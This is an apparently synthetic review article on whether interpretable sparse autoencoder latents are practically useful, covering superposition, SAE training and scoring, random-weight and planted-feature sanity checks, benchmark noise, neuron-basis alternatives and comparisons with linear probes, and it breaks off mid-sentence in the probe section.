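# Whether Interpretable Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Useful in Practice

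## Sparse autoencoders, interpretability scores and what counts as useful

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active units, many of which people can name. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, made SAEs a standard tool for studying language models from 2023 on. They hoped that units with clear names would make models easier to monitor, steer, edit and debug. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that the studies reach conflicting conclusions about how useful SAEs are, partly because they use different tasks and compare SAEs with different alternatives.

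### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In some layers, each coordinate of this vector is the output of a single neuron. Reading an activation one coordinate at a time is difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early SAE study from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that fires on Korean text, web requests, English dialogue and academic citations. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed the method in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, starting from the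 same problem and the same suspected cause, superposition.

The idea is that a model stores concepts as directions, and stores more of them than it has coordinates. A space with n coordinates has room for only n directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are present in any one piece of text, the small overlaps between directions do little harm. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

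x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is the activation, the f's are the directions of m features (the concepts or properties that the model represents), m is much larger than n, and almost all of the a's are zero for any given token. A neuron looks polysemantic because many of these directions have some component along it. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and later tests with random weights and known answers raised doubts about whether SAEs recover the directions it describes.

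Anthropic's researchers first tried to train models without superposition, but this did not produce neurons that each respond to a single feature. A small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows why. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time, and each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model can give A's token a probability of 1 when A is present but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Next-token training therefore favors the neuron that responds to more than one feature. The researchers left the model as it was and looked for more interpretable units after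 training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activation x into the values h of m units, the latents:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positive. The decoder then adds up one direction per latent, each scaled by that latent's value:

x̂ = Dh + c

The columns of D are the decoder directions, and training sets W, b, D and c. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of benchmarks for SAEs, give the standard loss as

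L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without activating fewer latents, by making their values small and the directions long. Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents active per token, but gradient descent cannot minimize a count directly, so they penalize the sum of the values instead. Many papers call latents "features". Distinguishing the two helps, because a feature is something in the model and a latent is the part of an SAE meant to capture it.

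A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), where the model uses the first coordinate for "this text is French" and the second for "this text is a contract". An SAE with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs the activation exactly, using the values 3 and 4. An SAE with the single direction (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs it exactly, using the value 5. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single direction, so the single direction gives a lower loss, provided that activations like this are common enough to warrant their own latent. By the triangle inequality, the penalty for one direction pointing straight at an activation is never larger than the penalty for several directions that add up to it.

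The loss doesn't depend on what the model does with x afterwards. If later layers use the language and the document type separately, the SAE has still found "French contracts", and someone inspecting that latent would find a clear, accurate label for it. But setting it to zero would turn (3, 4) into (0, 0) and remove both properties. The loss would be the same if the model did use one direction for French contracts, in which case the latent would be exactly right.

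Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar effect in real SAEs called feature absorption, which arises when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Accurate latents for the two concepts would both fire on every pig. The code is sparser if the mammal latent fires only on other mammals, so training tends towards that. A latent for words starting with S may fire on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%, because other latents have taken those over. Karvonen and colleagues also note that an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

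SAE variants differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE relies on the penalty above, while a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each token. A BatchTopK SAE applies that limit to a batch as a whole, so some tokens get more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold below which each latent stays off. A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation on its own. Some of these designs also address shrinkage, in which the penalty pulls active latents towards zero and the SAE underestimates how strongly each is present. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed shrinkage by using one computation to select the active latents and another to set their strength.

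Researchers have usually measured progress among these designs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, but this measure is unreliable. When Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs, the Matryoshka design did slightly worse than several others on that measure but much better on tests of whether separate concepts get separate latents.

### How language models score latents

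A large SAE has far too many latents for people to inspect, so language models do most of the describing and the grading. The procedure of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which later benchmarks adapted, runs like this:

1. Run the model and the SAE over a large sample of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each latent fires.
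2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short excerpts on which the latent fires, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a description of what they share.
3. Give the description to a scorer, another instance of a language model, together with a fresh mix of excerpts, and ask which of them make the latent fire.
4. Compare the answers with the latent's real activity. The share of correct answers is the interpretability score.

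This form of the test is called detection. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values.

A score means little unless the reader knows its chance level. Paulo and colleagues used 100 firing and 100 non-firing excerpts per latent, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. SAEBench uses 14 excerpts, ten chosen at random and four from text that fires the latent. A scorer that always answered "no" would be right on about ten of the 14, or 71%. On that scale, a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 is about a third of the gap between always answering "no" and a perfect score. Balanced accuracy averages the scorer's accuracy on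 firing excerpts and its accuracy on non-firing excerpts, so its chance level is 50% whatever the mix.

Even then, the test can leak its answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 latents of the small model GPT-2 from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents. The software that built the test had put more marks on non-firing excerpts than on firing ones, 3.6 against 1.9 on average. A rule that ignores the description and only checks whether an excerpt has the number of marks typical of non-firing excerpts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the description. That rule has to know the typical number in advance, but Chen also fixed a version that does not, then tested it on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844. SAEBench avoids this particular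 leak by showing its excerpts unmarked. Chen does not show that published rankings of latents are wrong, and the result casts more doubt on absolute scores than on comparisons between them. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if it beats every rule that ignores the description, and stops beating them when the descriptions are shuffled among latents.

Some evidence suggests that the scores still measure something real. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) presents a method that needs no descriptions. The scorer sees excerpts that activate a latent, along with one intruder that does not, and has to pick out the intruder.

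These tests measure what makes a latent fire, which can differ from how it affects the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that pushes the model to write words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that make it fire. When they also scored descriptions of latents' effects, they found a slight tendency for latents with low fuzzing scores to have effects that were easier to describe.

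### What the early papers hoped for

Bricken and colleagues considered a decomposition useful if people can say when each latent is active, if they can also say what changing it does later in the network and the two accounts agree, and if the latents together explain a large part of what the layer does. If these conditions were met, they expected to be able to monitor a network for a particular feature and change the network's behaviour in predictable ways. Their evidence came from a one-layer model. One latent fired on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

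Less than eight months later, in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to a commercial product. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. They reported a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that also fired on pictures of it, though the SAE was trained only on text. They also reported latents relevant to safety, including ones for insecure code, deception, flattery and bioweapons. The paper warned against making much of the mere existence of such latents, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

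Researchers came to use interpretability as a stand-in for usefulness, which was harder to measure. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledged that there was no agreed way to assess how useful an SAE's latents are for practical tasks, and called human interpretability "a plausible proxy". Researchers at the same laboratory later reported negative results on a practical task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the proxy itself in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*

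### Four uses and their competitors

Detecting a known concept is the simplest use of SAE latents. To detect medical advice in a text, for example, someone finds a latent that fires on it and monitors that latent. The alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that computes w·x + b from the whole activation x and learns w and b from labelled examples. In the (3, 4) example, a probe for French needs only w = (1, 0), and it works equally well whichever directions the SAE learned. Training a probe requires labels, but finding the right latent usually does too.

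Steering means changing a model's output while it runs. To steer with an SAE, one adds a latent's decoder direction v to the activation x. Wang and colleagues write this as x + (αm)v, where m is a typical scale for the latent, such as its highest value, and α controls the strength. A difference of means, which is the average activation over texts that show a concept minus the average over texts that do not, also gives a steering direction and takes less computation than an SAE. Prompting takes even less, because one only has to ask the model for the behaviour. Fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on chosen examples, is the standard method, though it takes data and computing time.

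Editing or removal has the stricter aim of taking out one thing, such as knowledge of dangerous biology or a classifier's use of gender to infer profession, while leaving the rest unchanged. The usual SAE method is ablation, which sets the relevant latents to zero, though some studies push them below zero. Because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the decoded change to the original activation, x + D(h′ − h), where h and h′ are the latent values before and after the edit. This preserves what the SAE missed, so reconstruction error isn't mistaken for an effect of the edit. Fine-tuning is an alternative here too, as is removing a direction found by a probe or a difference of means.

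In discovery tasks, the investigator doesn't know the concept beforehand. They may want to learn what separates two sets of texts, or whether a model has picked up a behaviour its developers never intended. Training a probe requires labels, so SAEs would seem to have the most to offer here. But there are alternatives, such as giving the texts to a language model and asking what stands out, or questioning the suspect model directly.

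Showing that a latent detects French, or makes a model write about bridges, establishes that an SAE works, but not that it works better than a method that takes less compute. The stronger claim requires a comparison with a strong alternative that has the same labels and as much tuning. In SAEBench, every SAE beat a detector restricted to single coordinates of the activation, but that is a much weaker baseline than a probe free to use all of them. The comparison should also include compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each SAE, on models of modest size, whereas a difference of means takes two averages and a subtraction. However, one SAE can be used for many questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues see the best case for SAEs where people repeatedly use the same set of latents, or where there is a demonstrated gain in precision or efficiency.

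### From readable to useful in four steps

Papers that go from readable latents to useful ones rely on an argument that they seldom spell out. It has four steps:

1. The description fits what the latent responds to.
2. The latent is a unit that the model computes with.
3. The concept people care about matches one latent or a few.
4. Acting on those latents beats methods that need no SAE.

Interpretability scores help show whether a latent's description fits. They are most informative when the excerpts on which the latent doesn't fire include near misses. If a latent responds only to contracts, the description "legal language" will still seem to fit when the other excerpts are random web pages.

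It is much harder to establish whether the model computes with the latent, and a successful intervention does not prove that it does. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, who studied a direction with two parts. One part varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, while the other can change the output but is normally inactive. Copying an activation's value along the combined direction from one prompt to another changes the model's answer, but through a pathway the model was not using. Interventions can also miss a latent that the model does use. If the model carries the same information along a second path, removing the latent will appear to do nothing.

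Even if every latent is described accurately, there may be no single latent that matches a whole concept. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 latents, one of which was for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, there were three for base64: one responded more to the letters, another more to the digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. All three labels are correct, but anyone monitoring only one of these latents would miss much of the base64. This splitting increases with SAE size, so a larger SAE can have latents with more precise descriptions and still be worse at flagging the broad concept.

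Showing that SAEs beat other methods requires direct comparison. The argument is looser than the numbered list suggests, because different uses depend on different steps. A detector can work well even if the model never uses the latent it monitors, as long as the latent still tracks the concept when the texts change. Steering can succeed through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, as the Makelov example shows. Removing knowledge is more demanding, because the model keeps whatever is also stored in latents that nobody found or in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. For discovery, a latent's description may only need to suggest a hypothesis that the investigator can then check by other means.

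## Tests with random weights and known answers

A latent can score well on interpretability without being a unit the model computes with, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check it against. Some researchers have therefore trained SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose. Others have used random weights in place of learned ones to see whether the usual scores fall.

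### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them, at varying strengths. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, advantages that no real experiment offers. All features were equally common in one version of the test, while in the other the rarest appeared in about one activation in 300,000 and the most common in one in 16, which is closer to the long tail of real SAEs.

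The test compares explained variance with feature recovery. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. To measure recovery, Korznikov and colleagues found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to each true feature. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

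When some features occurred more often than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all features occurred equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8.

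An SAE can reconstruct activations from the wrong directions because it has so many to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to a given vector has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35 with it, and the SAE can combine 20 directions to reconstruct the vector. Good reconstruction therefore shows that the dictionary covers the space well, but many different dictionaries can do that.

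TopK's near-perfect result shows that the true features could be recovered, at least when all of them were equally common. The artificial space is more crowded than a real model's. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, but only by about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. Real features are also correlated, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder. They repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, and the ranking was similar. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. Allowing 100 active latents raised the average to 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the others.

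### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three handicapped kinds of SAE:

- In a frozen decoder SAE, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In a frozen encoder SAE, the encoder weights stay random, so chance largely determines which texts make a latent fire. Training sets only the firing threshold and the decoder.
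- In a soft-frozen decoder SAE, everything learns, but each decoder direction has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

If the usual metrics measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features, these versions should score much worse than an ordinary SAE. Besides reconstruction and interpretability, the comparison used two other tests. One, sparse probing, picks the latent whose activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier on that latent alone.

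The other test, RAVEL, measures whether latents can be used to change one fact and leave others alone. For example, to change the fact that Paris is in France, the SAE encodes the model's activations at the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo". Training determines which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and the decoder turns the result back into an activation. If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language people speak there. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

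These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. But no single baseline produced all three near-matches. Those on interpretability and RAVEL came from the soft-frozen decoder, and the one on probing came from the fully frozen decoder.

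The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. If a vector of length one has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, the part perpendicular to that direction has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, and training can point this part in any perpendicular direction. The vector's overlap with a given feature can therefore reach about 0.6, roughly 30 times what a random direction would have by chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a particular feature, but a latent with an overlap of 0.6 can still be useful because it can add the feature to the reconstruction, along with some noise.

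A follow-up test by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that a small learned part is enough. Stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95 reduced the largest possible learned part to 0.44 and 0.31, but RAVEL scores only fell to 0.71 and 0.68. With no learned part, the score was about 0.55. Ordinary SAEs may behave similarly. In a JumpReLU SAE that they trained without restrictions, most decoder directions were still close to their random starts after 5% of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

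Another reason the frozen decoder's probing score is weak evidence is that probing uses only the latents' values, which come from the encoder, and this encoder was trained. Interpretability scores also use only these values. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for both, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance, probably because the test picks the best of 73,728 latents and some will track a concept by luck.

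Results elsewhere were similar for reconstruction but not for RAVEL. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on RAVEL and fully frozen ones scored about 0.49. An edit with no effect would score close to all of these, so the test provides little information about SAEs at those layers. Across all layers, models and baselines, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

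Training improves SAEs, but by less on these metrics than most people would have guessed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a judgment on SAEs. That seems right, since an SAE can have an interpretability score of 0.88 while its directions are still mostly random.

### Random models and random seeds

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They took open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned weights with random numbers of similar magnitude. They then trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the activations and scored 100 latents from each. As a control, they gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so that the model's input had no consistent meaning.

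In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and randomized versions were about the same, while the control was near chance. But in the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still receives text as input. Except in the control, the same token always starts from the same vector, so an SAE can easily find latents that fire on a single word, and a description such as "the word lion" then scores highly. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract things, while in randomized models it stayed low in every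 layer.

The trained and random models therefore produced different kinds of latents, and the interpretability score did not reflect the difference. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the score as evidence of what a model has learned, but less so for someone who has other evidence, such as the effect of removing a latent. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running a randomized model as a baseline and measuring how abstract latents are.

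Ordinary SAE training also starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a small Pythia model shared 42% of them, and two with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

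Many of the unmatched latents scored badly on interpretability, but some scored well. One, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87, yet the closest latent in the other SAE was almost unrelated to it. An interpretable latent may therefore be missing from another SAE trained on the same data, so failing to find a concept in one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

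The overlap in latents between SAEs trained with different seeds rose with longer training and fell with more latents. It was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. However, greater overlap doesn't necessarily mean better recovery of true features, since TopK SAEs performed best in the tests with planted features.

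Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAE latents aren't a model's basic building blocks, because they can be broken down further and different good SAEs don't all find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose recount that a second SAE, known as a meta-SAE, can decompose the latents of the first into more specific parts. They conclude that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up activations, and that others may be just as good.

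### The case for stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the older view that there is a correct list of features. They assume the superposition hypothesis and that at most K features are active at once. They prove that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the list is unique in a strong sense: a smaller dictionary can describe every text exactly only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many entries for one text.

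They illustrate the idea with someone who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree beside a sidewalk. The single word "sidewalktree" would save space in that person's vocabulary. But once a tree appears on its own, the person needs a second word to cancel the sidewalk, which eliminates the saving. The French contracts example in the previous section has the same structure.

Real SAEs have fewer latents than the model has features, so the theory also has to say what a small SAE will find. Peng and colleagues prove that, with the right sparsity, an SAE with m latents will recover feature i if

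pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of texts in which the feature is active, T(m) is the total frequency of all features rarer than the m-th most common, and C is a constant. A larger m leaves a smaller tail, so more features pass the test. For example, if frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the guaranteed number grows with the square root of m, and an SAE has to be four times as large to double it. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than this bound guarantees.

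To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

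Peng and colleagues also found that splitting can reverse. In one series of SAEs, the best latent for words starting with "a" got worse as the SAEs grew, because latents for narrower prefixes such as "ab" and "ap" activated on some of those words instead. It recovered in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest. Some of the splitting reported in earlier studies may therefore come from forcing L0, the number of active latents, too low.

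The percentages make these findings look more at odds with those of Paulo and Belrose than they are. Peng and colleagues tested whether the latents of a small SAE reappear in larger ones, and a small SAE has room mostly for common features. They also required only the decoder directions to match. Paulo and Belrose compared large SAEs with each other and required the encoders to match too, but they likewise found that the latents that appeared with every seed were the ones that fired most often. In the planted-feature test with uneven frequencies, the SAEs also recovered mainly the most common features. On this evidence, SAEs find common features fairly reliably and rare ones much less reliably.

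This is awkward for safety work, because concepts such as bioweapons are rare in ordinary text. The theory suggests fixing this by training the SAE on text where the concept is common. But Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, and they compared dictionaries without changing anything inside the models. A direction that appears in many SAEs is a stable property of the activations, but as the random transformers show, this doesn't establish that the model uses it.

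### How far to trust the benchmarks

Most comparisons between SAEs depend on the tests in SAEBench, which have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. Chanin used the spread of the results to calculate how far apart two single scores have to be before noise becomes an unlikely explanation, at the 95% level. This minimum difference was 0.004 for the overall RAVEL score, 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one latent. For one version of targeted probe perturbation (TPP), it was 0.083, while the average score was only 0.094.

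In single-latent probing, Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained and frozen decoder SAEs differ by 0.03, which is within this noise, although averaging over three seeds reduces the noise somewhat. With five latents, the gap is 0.05 and the noise threshold is only 0.012, so the more sensitive test does show a difference.

Chanin also ran the tests at many points during SAE training. Scores should go up as an SAE improves. On two tests they went down:

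- TPP trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one probe and checks that this probe suffers more than the others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which adapts an editing method called SHIFT, trains a deliberately biased probe and measures how much of the bias disappears along with the latents linked to it.

When 500 latents were removed, both scores fell during training, so untrained SAEs scored higher than trained ones. SCR also fell for two of four SAEs when only ten latents were removed, a standard setting. On artificial data with known features, better SAEs got lower SCR scores when many latents were removed. Chanin advises against using either test to evaluate SAEs.

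The other tests can distinguish very different SAEs but are less reliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between variants that were clearly larger than the variation between seeds. Four of these measured reconstruction. The other three were the overall RAVEL score and two settings of sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin rates sae-probes the most reliable test of the set. On several other tests, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds, so which variant wins in a single run depends mostly on chance.

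In the audit, interpretability scores were fairly repeatable but did not separate the Matryoshka variants. The planted-feature tests cannot check these scores against known features, because artificial activations come with no text for a language model to describe. Reconstruction error separated SAEs best, but the planted-feature tests show that it is a poor measure of whether an SAE has found the right features.

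### What an average score hides

Averaging an interpretability score over latents can mislead, even if the score is perfectly reliable. The usual procedure picks latents at random and weights them equally. But some latents fire on a tenth of all tokens and others on one in a million, so the average describes the dictionary rather than the latents active on a typical token.

Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents. A hundred of them each fire on 10% of tokens and have unclear descriptions, with a score of 0.6. The other 9,900 each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9. The plain average is 0.897, which looks excellent. On a typical token, though, about ten of the frequent latents are active and about ten of the rare ones, so half of what the SAE reports there is unclear. A fairer figure weights each latent's score sᵢ by the share of tokens pᵢ on which it fires:

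weighted score = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₘsₘ) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)

The denominator is L0. In the example, the weighted score is 0.75. A random sample of 100 latents would do little to reveal the problem, since it would contain only one frequent latent on average.

The right average depends on the use. Someone monitoring a single rare concept needs one clear latent for it and can ignore the frequent ones. The weighted score is more suitable for explaining why a model produced a particular answer, because the explanation has to deal with whichever latents were active at the time. A score that also accounted for how strongly each latent fires and how much it affects the output would be better still.

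### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the interpretability of neurons in their small model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Several groups argued in 2026 that this view is out of date. They use "neurons" to mean only the units inside a model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that these neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and used them to trace how models produce their outputs.

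The boldest version comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools. For example, one neuron that responds to the Titanic also seemed to have unrelated jobs, because the older tool looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron often fires when the next word is "boat". Cammarata also disputes the classic evidence for superposition in image models, and attributes it mainly to faults in their architecture. He acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on judgements about how many weak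 activations to count and what qualifies as a single job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a language model using those descriptions distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, as the previous section explained. In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. A description that passes this test captures something the model uses, which most SAE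 scores cannot establish.

A small share of neurons may still be a lot to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each family of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The latter figure amounts to thousands of neurons in each of several dozen layers, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained had between 80 and 320 active latents. These counts aren't strictly comparable, because SAEs discard some information and these SAEs read a different part of the model. Arora and colleagues' finding may still hold, because tracing one answer can take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions.

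*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output, not only what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when it fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it fires for the author of the fourth Gospel. It would look clearly polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

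If these results hold up, readability is no longer an advantage unique to SAEs. Neurons need no extra training, don't vary with an SAE's seed, leave no reconstruction error, and are by construction units that the model computes with. The remaining argument for SAEs is that they might gather a concept spread over many neurons into one or a few latents. That is an argument about usefulness, and it makes neurons another baseline for SAEs to beat. In early practical tests of neurons, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which are also the main competitor to SAEs.

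## Detecting known concepts: comparisons with linear probes

Researchers have compared SAEs with an alternative more thoroughly for detection than for any other use. If latents correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should do about as well as a linear probe on the whole activation, and it should generalize better to texts unlike its training examples. In most tests the opposite was true, with exceptions that include one in a commercial product.

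### How to build a sparse probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest comparison. They built each SAE probe in four steps:

1. Run the language model on labelled texts and record the activation at the last token of each.
2. Pass these activations through the SAE's encoder to get the latent values.
3. Compare each latent's average value on texts with and without the concept, and keep the k latents for which the two averages differ most.
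4. Train a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those k values.

The resulting probe computes

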